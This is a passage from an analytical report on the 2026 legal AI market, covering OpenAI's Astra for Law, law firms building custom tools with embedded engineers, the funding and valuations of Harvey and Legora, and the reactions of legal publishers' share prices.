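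Thomson Reuters also connected its research to Claude on the day the connector came out, but only for paying customers (LawSites, *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude*, 2026). A small company that charges for access to cases cannot undercut a free service, and it lacks the publishers' editorial content. Better answers are unlikely to save it either, since in Vals AI's 2025 test of research tools, Midpage scored only two points higher overall than ChatGPT, which had no legal database.

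Such a company can still sell analysis of how later courts have treated a decision. Lawyers need a tool that tracks this, called a citator, because relying on an overruled case can lose them the argument and embarrass them in front of the judge. Descrybe and Midpage both offer this kind of information through their plugins. But Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* to launch a free AI citator in 2026. It has been recruiting volunteer experts to prepare the data and is not known to have released the tool by early December. Lawyers will probably be slow to trust a new citator, which gives the companies some time.

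Selling records that CourtListener does not have is a safer business. Trellis collects data from US state trial courts and claims to hold more than 2.5 billion records, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Having Already Launched a Claude Connector, Trellis Extends AI Access* (2026). State trial courts keep their records in many separate local systems, so a competitor would need years and a lot of money to collect them. Litigators want these records because they show how a particular judge has ruled on the kind of motion they are about to file. Trellis offers its data through both Claude and ChatGPT, but it also launched its own assistant, Trellis Chat, in August, so it is still trying to bring lawyers to its own site.

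Free case law also lowers the cost of starting a research product. Free Law Project's *Volunteers Needed* mentions that HeinOnline, a database best known for its law journals, has added a case-law service that runs on CourtListener's data. Companies like Descrybe and Midpage can save money the same way, but so can anyone who wants to compete with them.

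## Law firms and legal departments that buy directly from OpenAI

A law firm can also do without a legal AI company by buying ChatGPT Enterprise and building the tools it needs on top. The licence alone is seldom enough, because a general assistant has no information about how the firm negotiates or which of its old agreements are worth copying. OpenAI therefore places some of its engineers with law firms to help the lawyers turn the firm's negotiating rules and precedents (earlier documents that it reuses as models) into tools. In its launch post for Astra for Law, OpenAI called this building ChatGPT "around your firm's expertise".

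Some firms had chosen to buy directly from OpenAI before Astra for Law existed. On 22 July 2026 the New York firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher announced that it would give ChatGPT Enterprise to the whole firm and develop tools with OpenAI, as LawFuel's *Legal AI News* (2026) reported. Astra for Law makes buying directly more attractive by adding a library of US law.

OpenAI's embedded engineers threaten Harvey and Legora more than a better model would. Legora's chief executive says his company can sell service that a lab cannot, but OpenAI is providing that service to a few firms.

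### From a new draft to proposed redlines

Of these tools, the one described in the most detail is from Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm known for mergers. The firm announced it as a custom tool "Built in Collaboration with OpenAI". Riley reported that this agreement analyser uses the firm's playbooks and selected precedents to review a new deal, then proposes redlines (tracked changes) based on what it finds. The firm's playbooks are confidential, so the rules and numbers in the following example are invented.

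Suppose the firm's client is buying a smaller competitor for $500 million, and the seller's lawyers send a first draft of the purchase agreement. Under the draft, if the seller's statements about the business turn out to be false, the buyer can recover at most 5% of the price, or $25 million, and has 12 months to make a claim.

An associate opens the draft in the analyser. The software splits the draft into clauses and gives the model each clause with the playbook's rule on that issue. For buyers, the rule might be to ask for a cap of 15%, settle for 10%, and always insist on an exception for fraud. The model also receives the matching clauses from recent deals of similar size, in which the firm's clients got 10% and 18 months.

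The model changes 5% to 15% and 12 months to 18, and adds the missing sentence about fraud. In a comment beside the clause, it gives the fallback of 10% and cites the precedents that support it. The associate checks each change, and a partner decides what to send. That decision requires judgement that a playbook can't replace. For example, the partner might drop the demand for 15% if another bidder is waiting.

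Someone who knows the firm's past deals has to choose which agreements the tool should use as precedents. A large firm has thousands of old purchase agreements, and in many of them its client made concessions from a weak position. A tool that used those as models would propose concessions nobody had asked for. Harvey and Legora already sell software that checks a contract against a playbook, so the embedded engineers probably contribute most by sorting the old agreements with the lawyers and testing the results.

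A firm also has a competitive reason to build its own tools, since its rivals can buy any workflow that Harvey sells. Sullivan & Cromwell's rivals cannot buy its analyser, but they may be able to get something similar. Even if the playbooks stay secret, OpenAI's engineers now know how to build such a tool and can do it faster at the next firm.

### Diligence, permissions and side letters

Ropes & Gray is working with OpenAI on a tool for due diligence, the checks that a buyer's lawyers make before a deal. The seller puts the target company's contracts and other papers into a secure online folder, called the data room. The buyer's lawyers search it for problems, such as a clause that lets an important supplier cancel if the company changes hands. According to *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (Sugue, 2026), the tool should follow the same steps as the firm's lawyers and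 produce a report on each issue within hours, instead of the several days that teams of lawyers now take.

That is a design goal, since the tool was still in development in late September and the firm gave no timetable. But Harvey's Review Table and the first product to use Thomson Reuters' own model are also meant for reviewing large sets of documents, so a firm that builds a good diligence tool has less need of either.

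Riley also lists Cooley, which represents many technology companies, among the firms with their own tools. Latham & Watkins is instead working on permissions, ethical walls and client instructions, a project OpenAI mentioned at the launch.

The agreement analyser shows why that work is difficult. The software has to exclude deals behind an ethical wall before any of them reach the model, because a competitor's terms may otherwise affect the model's answer even if it never cites them. A client might also allow AI on its own matters but forbid the firm to reuse its documents for anyone else, so the system has to track what each document may be used for as well as who may open it. If Latham and OpenAI solve these problems, OpenAI can offer the solution to every law firm, which could harm Harvey and Legora more than any single firm's drafting tool would.

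A firm can also get a custom tool from a company that isn't a frontier lab. On 3 December 2026 Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, which sets up private equity funds for many of the largest investment firms, announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and builds AI applications. Scale AI's *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026) explains that each investor in a new fund usually negotiates its own terms in a side letter, and one fund can involve several hundred of these letters. Associates now search for the right earlier clause by hand and adapt it line by line. The new tool searches a bank of past provisions and writes a first draft. Early estimates suggest this could take up to 50% less time.

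This work is narrow and valuable, and it depends on one firm's history, so a general product like Harvey's is unlikely to do it as well without similar customisation. Legal AI companies could therefore lose custom projects to software builders as well as to OpenAI.

### Customers that are also OpenAI's lawyers

Two of OpenAI's showcase customers have also done legal work for it. Sullivan & Cromwell advised OpenAI on its partnership with Microsoft. Cooley advised it on setting up the business that supplies embedded engineers, according to Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026).

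This isn't improper, but it makes these firms a poor guide to what others will do. They had a reason to please OpenAI as a client, already knew the company, and probably got more attention from its engineers than an ordinary customer would. Willkie, Ropes & Gray and AT&T, whose legal department signed up in October, may be more representative, but OpenAI would need many more such customers to visibly affect the vendors' sales.

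### Whether OpenAI can do this for many firms

OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 to place engineers with customers on a larger scale. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would majority-own and control the company, with 19 investment firms, consultancies and technology contractors as partners. The company started with more than $4 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and other specialists in this work. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that a second purchase in July would bring the total to hundreds of engineers.

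The engineers first look for where AI would help a customer most, then choose a few tasks with the customer's managers. They work inside the organisation to build and test a system for those tasks and connect it to the customer's data. Sullivan & Cromwell's analyser would fit this description well.

OpenAI named no law firm when it announced the Deployment Company, and it did not disclose the company's target industries or prices, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. The engineers at the law firms may work for OpenAI itself, not the Deployment Company. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Launches 'Deployment Company'* (2026) described large law firms and in-house departments as possible targets, and noted that about two dozen small legal consultancies already offer the same kind of help. The Deployment Company could therefore serve law firms, but there is no public evidence that it does.

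It may reach in-house departments first. Its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, nearly all of which have contracts to manage. If a private equity firm sends the engineers into a company it owns, contract review is an obvious task to give them. A legal AI company could then lose a customer without a chance to bid.

Engineers are also scarce. A team of three for each of the 100 largest American law firms would take 300 people, which could be most of the Deployment Company's staff, and banks, retailers and manufacturers want engineers too. Law is a small market for OpenAI, whose revenue was around $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an Artificial Lawyer figure that Faisal cites. Harvey's revenue is about $100 million a quarter, so taking all of its business would add about 1%. OpenAI will probably send engineers to the most prestigious firms,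 whose names help it sell, and leave most others to use ChatGPT without them.

### What a firm pays to build its own tools

The cost of the model is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI charges API customers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its newer general model, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). A firm that uses ChatGPT Enterprise pays under its own contract, so these prices are only a guide.

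Suppose a data room holds 5,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each. Reading all 50 million tokens once costs $400, and writing 1,000 tokens about each document costs another $200. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, would do the same job for $150. Even ten passes with the more expensive model would cost $6,000, less than nine hours of an associate's time at $700 an hour. For work like this, the cost of the model should not stop a large firm from building its own system.

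The engineers who maintain a firm's tools cost more. If a firm needs three, at $300,000 a year each, it spends $900,000 a year on them. Asplund's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* puts Legora's initial price at about $250 per user a month and Harvey's at about $1,200. The table compares these costs over a year.

| Lawyers in the firm | Legora, $250 a month each | Harvey, $1,200 a month each | Three engineers |
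|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $60,000 | $288,000 | $900,000 |
| 200 | $600,000 | $2.9 million | $900,000 |
| 1,000 | $3 million | $14.4 million | $900,000 |

On these figures, the engineers cost less than Legora for firms with more than 300 lawyers, and less than Harvey for firms with more than 62. But the comparison makes building tools look like a better deal than it is. The firm also has to pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, and three engineers can maintain a few tools, but not a replacement for everything in Harvey. Large customers also pay less than Harvey's full price, since Asplund reports aggressive discounts from both companies.

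A firm that buys directly has to keep maintaining its tools, because both the law and the models change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is cheaper and scored higher on a test of professional tasks, so a firm would want to switch, but first it has to check that its tools still work. A change that improves most answers could still make the model miss one kind of clause. To catch such errors, Scale AI tests Simpson Thacher's tool at every update on provisions from the firm's own documents, using answers that the firm's lawyers have verified. Harvey does such testing once and spreads the cost over all its customers.

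Someone also has to train new associates, answer questions and fix the tool when it fails during a deal. Embedded engineers can do this until they leave, when the firm will need its own staff or a support contract. If only one engineer understands the analyser and that person resigns, the firm has a serious problem.

Buying directly from OpenAI also makes a firm dependent on a single lab. The firm can move its playbooks and chosen precedents to any other product because they are ordinary documents. The connections, instructions and tests around them are harder to move if the engineers designed them for ChatGPT. A Harvey customer can switch to another lab's model without changing software, but a firm whose tools run in ChatGPT would have to rebuild at least some of them.

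The conflicts between clients that Harvey's Pereyra describes make this worse. The Legal AI Index's *Sullivan & Cromwell*, an unsigned directory entry and so not a strong source, lists work by the firm for both OpenAI and its competitor xAI. The firm may therefore need a second tool even if it is happy with the first.

### Whether the firms kept their other vendors

Legal AI vendors lose revenue when a firm cancels a product such as Harvey to pay for ChatGPT, but suffer little immediate harm when it adds ChatGPT to the products it already uses. Press releases about new tools rarely make clear whether the firm has cancelled an existing one.

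Ropes & Gray told Sugue that it uses several tools and does not rely on a single platform. That suggests its spending on OpenAI is in addition to its spending on other tools, although the firm did not name the other products. Sullivan & Cromwell has also worked with more than one supplier. According to the Legal AI Index, the firm developed AIDA, a tool for finding evidence in lawsuits, with LAER AI. Latham has been testing Relativity's new assistant while advising OpenAI on permissions. It is unclear whether Sullivan & Cromwell, Cooley, Latham or Willkie subscribed to Harvey, Legora or CoCounsel before they worked with OpenAI, or whether they do now.

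Large firms were already buying overlapping products before September. Asplund found that some had contracts with both Harvey and Legora and moved licences between lawyers as projects changed. Richard Tromans, the founder of Artificial Lawyer, argued in June that most large firms would not commit to one lab, partly because they like having a choice of suppliers. They can also benefit from a lab's progress without buying from it, since a better OpenAI model soon appears in Harvey or Legora.

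A vendor can lose a lot of revenue even when a customer stays. Suppose a firm has 400 Harvey licences at $1,200 a month and starts using ChatGPT for simple questions. At renewal it keeps 250 licences and shares them among its lawyers. The firm is still a Harvey customer, but Harvey has lost $2.16 million a year, more than a third of the contract. Customer counts would not show this loss, and a firm that announces it uses many tools may still have made such a cut.

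Price cuts are also ambiguous because Legora's contract values were falling before Astra for Law. By the time of Asplund's article, the average value of a Legora contract had fallen from about $280,000 a year to about $100,000, as Harvey and Legora competed by offering six-month terms and contracts for as few as five licences. Some of the fall reflects smaller first orders. A further decline this winter would not show on its own that OpenAI had taken business from them.

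### Small firms

A firm with 20 lawyers cannot sensibly employ three engineers, and OpenAI is unlikely to send it any. The firm can choose between a finished legal product and ChatGPT with little customization. Tromans expected many small firms to choose OpenAI or Anthropic because it was easier.

Small firms could plausibly use OpenAI directly instead of a legal AI vendor to draft letters and summarise documents, since they may not need much more than a good general model for this work. They are less likely to replace the software that runs the firm, which records its deadlines, invoices and clients' money. A vendor that sells both this software and an AI assistant, as Clio does, can keep a customer who uses the assistant less. Harvey and Legora are in a weaker position, though their small contracts let small firms try them cheaply.

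### In-house departments and contract software

In-house legal departments face fewer obstacles to buying directly than law firms do. Their only client is their employer, so they don't need ethical walls between clients, although they still have to restrict access to matters such as dismissals and planned mergers. If the employer already pays for ChatGPT Enterprise, the department can try it on contracts at little extra cost. In-house lawyers also benefit from every hour they save, whereas a law firm that bills by the hour may lose revenue unless it changes its prices.

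The most prominent example is AT&T, whose legal department is working with OpenAI on what the company calls "the AI-enabled in-house legal department of the future", as Law360 Pulse's *AT&T Partners With OpenAI For Legal Dept. Revamp* reported on 9 October. A company with four lawyers is too small to get the direct help from OpenAI that AT&T gets, and may find it easier to buy a product that already has an approval process and a support contact.

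Tromans made a much stronger prediction on 2 June, in the most extreme of three scenarios. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made a serious effort to sell to the legal market, in-house departments would gradually move to their products, especially for routine contract work. Contract management companies would "face a precipice", and some would collapse. He expected document management systems and companies with large private databases to suffer much less. In his milder scenarios, the big companies put in little effort or lost interest.

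OpenAI's effort so far, including sending engineers to law firms, looks closer to the extreme scenario. There is less evidence of the predicted effect on vendors. One industry insider told Tromans that "nearly everyone is looking to sell", but that may be because owners are afraid or because buyers are paying high prices for anything with AI in it. Harvey's October count of in-house customers shows no sudden exodus, but a month is too short for most customers to leave.

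According to Juro, nearly all in-house lawyers already used general AI tools in 2025, when Juro was still selling them contract software. Surveys of how many in-house lawyers use ChatGPT therefore would not settle whether buying directly from OpenAI replaces buying from legal AI companies.

The prediction also doesn't distinguish between kinds of contract software. Specialist review tools are probably more exposed than contract management companies, the group Tromans singled out. A tool that mainly suggests changes to a contract in Word competes directly with ChatGPT for Word, and its customers can stop using it without moving any records. A company that drafts in ChatGPT still needs the records in a contract management system like Ironclad's, whose plugin lets ChatGPT search its contracts and workflows, as Ambrogi reported.

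Contract renewals will be the first real test of how Astra for Law affects Harvey and Legora. A customer that signed a six-month contract with either company just after Astra for Law launched will have to decide in March 2027 whether to renew and how many licences to keep. A customer that signed a one-year contract just before the launch can wait until September 2027.

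## Funding, valuations and share prices

Legora announced a large funding round five weeks after Astra for Law launched, and neither that round nor the legal publishers' share prices show clear damage from the product. Contract renewals will provide little evidence of its effect before March 2027. Investors do take competition from the AI labs seriously, as they showed in February by selling the publishers' shares heavily when Anthropic released a legal plugin.

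### The rounds of 2026

Legora announced on 10 March, in *$550M Series D* (2026), that it had raised $550 million at a valuation of $5.55 billion. That was triple its October 2025 valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Legora Raises $550 Million for US Expansion* (2026). In April, Nvidia's venture arm, the software company Atlassian and others added $50 million, raising the valuation to $5.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Atlassian Invest in AI Legal Tech Startup Legora* (2026).

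Harvey raised $200 million on 25 March at a valuation of $11 billion, up from $8 billion in December. On 9 September it raised another $550 million at $15.5 billion. Ambrogi reported that Harvey had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and had more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 law firms.

The first big round after the launch was Legora's, on 21 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*, reported that Legora had raised $550 million at a valuation of $8.8 billion. It had more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue and over 2,400 customers. Five investors were new to the company, including the fund managers Fidelity and Capital Group. The new investors' decisions are more informative than those of existing backers, who had earlier stakes to protect. J.P. Morgan, another of the five, had invested in Harvey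 in July, so it seems to be betting on the market as a whole.

| Round | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, March | $11 billion | about $220 million | about 50 |
| Legora, March and April | $5.6 billion | just over $100 million | just under 56 |
| Harvey, September | $15.5 billion | just over $400 million | just under 39 |
| Legora, October | $8.8 billion | just over $200 million | just under 44 |

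Harvey's March revenue is calculated from a multiple of about 50 given in Tremendous, an angel investor's blog. On these figures, both companies' multiples fell by a little over a fifth between spring and autumn. Harvey's fell before OpenAI launched Astra for Law and Legora's fell after, so the launch does not seem to have made investors much more cautious. Multiples usually shrink as a company grows, because it gets harder to keep doubling revenue. But this compares only two companies, and a high valuation from one keen investor could hide a real effect.

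Legora was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $10 billion in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation*), but it got less. Astra for Law launched between those reports and the deal, so it may explain some of the gap. But companies also tend to ask for more than they expect to get, and Legora faced other new competition. Google expanded its legal offering in August, and Microsoft launched one six days before Legora's announcement (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*).

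Legora's headline valuation may also overstate investors' confidence. Law360's *Legora Hits $8.8B Valuation In $550M Funding Round* describes the $8.8 billion as post-money, meaning it includes the $550 million of new cash. Investors therefore valued the company before the investment at $8.25 billion, 47% more than in April, although its revenue had roughly doubled.

Venture investors also usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold. Legora had raised $866 million by the end of April, according to Pipeline Road (2026), so its total by October was about $1.4 billion. If its investors have the usual terms, they would recover their money even if Legora sold for $3 billion, about a third of its valuation. An investor could therefore agree to the October price while thinking that OpenAI might seriously harm Legora.

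Annual recurring revenue can also overstate what a company actually earns in a year. A customer that signs a six-month contract for $50,000 adds $100,000 to it, even if the customer doesn't renew. Both companies have offered contracts that short.

### The growth that Harvey needs

Harvey's September valuation of $15.5 billion was 38.75 times its annual recurring revenue of $400 million. Tremendous put the usual multiple for listed subscription software companies at about 4, which would value Harvey at $1.6 billion. Nearly all of Harvey's valuation therefore depends on revenue it does not have yet.

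For an investor to earn 20% a year for five years, a modest target for such a risky company, Harvey would have to be worth $38.6 billion in September 2031 ($15.5 billion × 1.2⁵). If its growth had slowed by then and it was worth ten times its revenue, it would need revenue of $3.86 billion, almost ten times what it has now, which would require growth of 57% a year. If it was worth four times its revenue, it would need revenue of $9.6 billion and growth of 89% a year. Any new shares Harvey issued would raise the revenue and growth required in both cases.

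Westlaw and LexisNexis together bring in about $4.8 billion a year, and even the easier target equals four fifths of that. To reach it, Harvey would have to take over much of the work that lawyers now do by hand or with other software. The research firm Bernstein estimates the wider market for legal technology and workflow at $25 billion, of which Harvey would need about 15%.

Astra for Law could therefore make Harvey much less valuable without taking any of its existing customers. If it slowed Harvey's growth from 57% to 40% a year, revenue would still grow more than fivefold, to $2.15 billion in 2031. But at the same multiple and required return, Harvey would be worth $8.6 billion today, 44% less than investors paid. Harvey could therefore have strong sales in the autumn of 2026 even if the launch had harmed it, and its valuation could fall well before any fall in sales.

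### What Harvey's investors knew

Harvey's round came eight days before the launch, but Artificial Lawyer had reported OpenAI's plans for law on 18 May, and OpenAI hired Boehmig about two weeks later. The September investors had therefore had three months to consider OpenAI as a competitor, and they still agreed to a valuation 41% higher than in March.

Harvey's investors may have known more about OpenAI's plans than the public did. Harvey almost certainly knew about Astra for Law by 9 September, because it had a ChatGPT plugin ready on launch day and OpenAI named Harvey as a future customer for the API version. Investors about to spend $550 million would normally ask about OpenAI's plans, but what Harvey told them is not public.

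Harvey's funding round is good evidence that the prospect of competition from OpenAI did not deter professional investors. It doesn't show how they judged the product's test results, its price, or the November decision to let every ChatGPT Enterprise customer request access. There is also no way to tell what Harvey would have been worth if OpenAI had stayed out of law; it might have raised the same money at a $20 billion valuation.

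Smaller companies also kept raising money after OpenAI's plans came out. The Fashion Law's *Legal Tech Funding and M&A Tracker* (2026) lists 15 investments between 2 June and 4 August. One was $70 million for Wordsmith, whose software handles routine requests for in-house legal departments. OpenAI is well placed to enter that market, but Wordsmith announced its round on 3 June, and its investors had probably agreed the terms before they heard about Boehmig. Many of the others were small rounds for companies in narrow fields, such as patent applications or the defence of medical malpractice suits.

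Legal technology companies raised a little over $1.3 billion in the first four months of 2026, according to figures from Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, cited by Pipeline Road. The two leaders, Harvey and Legora, accounted for $800 million of that, so their success in raising money is a poor guide to the prospects of the hundreds of other vendors.

### How the publishers' shares fell

Shares in legal software companies were reacting to news from AI labs well before Astra for Law. In autumn 2025 OpenAI described tools it had built for its own staff, including DocuGPT, a contract tool it had not put on sale. Business Insider's *Inside the battle in legal tech to 'OpenAI-proof' its business* noted that the headlines coincided with a double-digit percentage fall in the shares of DocuSign, which sells electronic signatures and contract management software.

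Share prices fell much further after Anthropic released its legal plugin. On 3 February 2026, Thomson Reuters fell 16%, RELX fell 14%, and Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher that also serves lawyers, fell 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* reported that LegalZoom fell 19.2%.

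The plugin was probably the trigger, but it cannot explain the whole decline. *Relx, Wolters Kluwer tumble on Claude legal plug-in* (Indyk and Masoni) reported during the day that Wolters Kluwer was down 7.2% since the previous close and 58% since its peak in February 2025, so it had already lost about 55% before that morning. According to a Reuters item on Stockopedia, Anthropic announced the plugin on a Friday and the shares fell on the following Tuesday. The delay suggests that investors were not immediately sure what the news meant.

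Investors may also have sold Thomson Reuters shares over a threat mainly to one part of its business. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* argued that Anthropic's plugin threatened the company's software for automating legal work more than its legal database. The shares cover both, so their price doesn't show which part investors were worried about.

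The publishers' sales have held up since. *RELX, Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer H1 2026* (Logue, 2026) found that all three grew faster in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Logue thought investors were "pricing a collapse that is not happening", but warned that the big technology companies' tools cost a fraction as much, are only slightly worse and keep improving. In October RELX reported that revenue from its legal business had risen 10% over nine months and kept its forecast for the year, according to *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (Koopman, 2026). Astra for Law launched only two weeks before the end of that period, and about as long before the end of Thomson Reuters' third quarter.

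A company's shares can fall while its sales grow, for the same reason that Harvey could lose value while gaining customers. Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, and investors cannot tell from a few good quarters whether law firms will still pay for Westlaw in 2035.

### Separating the launch from the market

A share moves every day for reasons that have nothing to do with any one product. To isolate the effect of a launch, analysts subtract the move that they would have expected anyway. A simple version uses beta, a measure of how strongly a share usually moves with the market:

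abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

For example, if a publisher's shares have a beta of 0.8 and fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2%, the market accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the fall. The other 1.4 points could be due to the launch.

RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) lists the average price the company paid each day for the shares it bought back in the week of the launch.

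| Date in September 2026 | Average price paid (pence) | Change from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2,597 | – |
| 15 | 2,531 | –2.5% |
| 16 | 2,516 | –0.6% |
| 17 (launch) | 2,566 | +2.0% |
| 18 | 2,527 | –1.5% |

The London market closes at 8.30 in the morning San Francisco time, so investors there probably had their first chance to react to the launch on 18 September. Lewallen (2026) reported the news in Britain the same day in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms*. RELX's average share price fell 1.5% that day, less than it fell on 15 September, and remained slightly above its 16 September average.

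These figures are average prices from RELX's own share purchases, not closing prices, and are not adjusted for the market's move. If the market fell 1.5% on the 18th, the launch may have had no effect, but if it rose 1%, RELX did noticeably worse than expected. Even an exact calculation could easily miss a moderate effect, because RELX's price typically moved by about 2% a day that week and an abnormal fall would have to reach roughly 4% to stand out from chance. RELX was worth about £44 billion, so the launch could have reduced its value by more than £1 billion without causing a statistically significant fall in the share price.

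The figures rule out a fall like February's. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of Thomson Reuters or Wolters Kluwer, or of any of the three companies around the November update, so it is not known whether their shares did worse than the market on those dates.

The estimated effect also depends on the benchmark. On 3 February, shares in several London-listed data and software companies, including Experian and Sage, fell between 6% and 12%. RELX's 14% fall was about 5 percentage points larger than the middle of that range. But those companies probably fell partly because of the same news, so subtracting their losses removes some of the effect that the analyst is trying to measure. Using a broad index would overstate the effect, because it would attribute a fall in the whole software industry to the legal plugin.

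Investors were expecting something like Astra for Law, so a small reaction in September would not show that they thought it was harmless. Suppose a publisher's shares would be worth 100 without competition from OpenAI and 80 with it. If investors think OpenAI has an 80% chance of entering the market, they will pay 84 before the launch, and the launch will lower the price to 80, a fall of less than 5%. If they think the chance is 10%, they will pay 98, and the same launch will lower the price by 18%.

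By 17 September, investors had known about OpenAI's plans for four months and about Anthropic's legal tools for longer. A better test of OpenAI's effect would use 18 May, when the plans first became public, and the days around Boehmig's hiring. The November update was even less of a surprise than the launch.

### Where investors expect the profit to go

Tremendous predicted in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would crush Harvey and Legora. Its author, an angel investor with no money in legal technology, wrote that anyone with money in the sector should be selling. The post starts with a lawyer at a financial technology company who knows about Harvey and Legora but finds ChatGPT does everything she needs. It then argues that the labs can spend more on data and computing, attract better researchers, and reach lawyers who already use their products at home.

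The point about reach is the most convincing. Harvey and Legora have to pay to get lawyers' attention, which OpenAI already has. According to LawFuel, Legora hired the actor Jude Law for an advertising campaign in April, after which unprompted visits to its website reportedly rose by 900% in a month.

The point about data is weaker. Court decisions are free, and publishers will not necessarily sell their annotations to a lab because it is rich. The lawyer in the story is also an easy customer for OpenAI, since she works in-house at a technology company and does not need ethical walls between clients. Harvey and Legora have both roughly doubled their revenue since the spring, which would be unlikely if their products were no better than ChatGPT. They could still lose in the long run, but the predicted collapse has not started.

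In June, Watson and Gulati (2026) published a different forecast, *The Moat, Not the Model*, for Activant Capital, an investment firm that backs fast-growing companies. They think models are turning into infrastructure that many suppliers sell at similar prices, and that the profit will go to whoever owns something a model cannot produce, such as a licence to practise law, exclusive legal data, or a record of each client's past work built up over years. Activant wants to invest in such companies, and the paper serves as an invitation to their founders, so the firm has an interest in the view that startups can survive the labs.

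Their evidence for cheap models is a legal benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% in June and DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, scored 80.8%. That 7.8-point gap means DeepSeek V3 made 68% more mistakes (19.2% against 11.4%), and lawyers pay to avoid mistakes. Harvey's Tenet is better evidence for their view because it shows that a customer can make an open model useful for legal work.

Both arguments suggest poor prospects for a company that sells only software around someone else's model. Watson and Gulati expect such companies to come under pressure from both the labs and the publishers. They point out that Harvey's agreement with LexisNexis lets Harvey search the publisher's content but not train models on it. In their view, a company in that position depends on licensed content for its advantage, and the licensor can charge more for it. They disagree with Tremendous mainly about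 whether the labs will keep the profit they take from legal software, or compete it away and leave it to the owners of data and licences.

Watson and Gulati also expected the labs to stay out of specialised work. They quoted OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, who said in February that the company was "not going to build everything ourselves". Three months after their paper, OpenAI launched a product for lawyers with its own library of US law. The launch counts against their prediction, although OpenAI also released plugins for Harvey, Legora and the publishers, which is largely consistent with it.

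Investors have not followed Activant's advice so far. Activant's favourites include companies that combine AI with a licensed law firm, and some of these have raised money easily. Norm Ai, which also sells compliance software, was worth $1.2 billion in July, Manifest OS $750 million in April, and Crosby a reported $400 million. But the three together are worth about a tenth as much as Harvey and Legora. Investors either think those two own something valuable after all, such as their place in the daily work of large firms, or are paying too much for growth.

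### Companies looking for a buyer

Less fashionable companies have had a harder time. The insider said nearly everyone was looking to sell, and by early June several sources had given Artificial Lawyer lists of companies on the market. The lists included well-known names, and many of the companies could not find a buyer. Astra for Law came more than three months later, so it cannot have caused this, though OpenAI's plans may have made buyers more careful.

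There were other reasons to sell. Watson and Gulati cite surveys suggesting that a typical top-100 American law firm uses 18 AI tools, is testing six and is considering 22 more. No firm will keep paying for all of them, so many vendors would have lost customers even if the labs had never taken an interest in law.

Robin AI, a London company that reviewed contracts, had already collapsed in early 2026. Some of its clients moved to competitors. Microsoft hired several of its engineers but did not buy the company, so it evidently saw little value in the software or customer list. Stronger companies have been buying others. Legora bought five between March and July, including Qura, a Swedish legal search company, and Wexler, whose software checks facts in lawsuits.

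At least three sales have followed the launch of Astra for Law, including those of UnitedLex and Bundledocs. Repario, which handles electronic evidence, bought UnitedLex, which does outsourced legal work, on 28 September (Ambrogi, 2026, *In A Marriage of Two ALSPs, Repario Acquires UnitedLex*). Two weeks later, Legal Futures' *Opus 2 acquires Bundledocs to advance its position as the leader* (2026) announced the sale of Bundledocs, whose software assembles documents for court. Neither UnitedLex nor Bundledocs competes closely with Astra for Law, and buyers and sellers usually negotiate for months, so both deals were probably under way before 17 September.

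The third seller, Tilder, is more like the companies that OpenAI threatens, because it ran an AI platform for legal work. Rose (2026), in *Startup-focused law firm acquires AI platform to boost services*, reported its sale on 18 November. The buyer, a law firm that advises fast-growing companies, wanted Tilder's technology for its own services. Watson and Gulati would have picked this kind of owner, since a law firm can charge clients for finished legal work and does not have to persuade other firms to buy another AI tool.

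## Other AI labs in law, and labs in other professions

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all released products for lawyers by the time OpenAI launched Astra for Law. A law firm that drops Harvey or Legora could be moving to any of the four companies, so OpenAI would not necessarily be the cause of the loss. In software development, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier begun selling coding tools that competed with startups using their models. Those startups' experience is the best available guide to what could happen in law, although lawyers and programmers buy software very differently.

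### Anthropic's plugins

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic published 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, a program that carries out tasks using the files in a folder on the user's computer. Each plugin was a bundle of instructions and commands for one kind of work, and one of them was for in-house lawyers. According to LawNext's *Anthropic's legal plugin for Claude Cowork may be the opening salvo* (2026), no maker of general models had put a legal workflow into its own product before.

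With one command, a lawyer could have Claude compare a contract with the department's playbook, mark each clause green, yellow or red, and suggest new wording. Another command sorted incoming confidentiality agreements into those the company could sign, those a lawyer should look at, and those that needed a full review. Several legal AI companies sell much the same thing. Anthropic also let anyone copy and change the instructions, so an in-house team could adapt them without waiting for a vendor.

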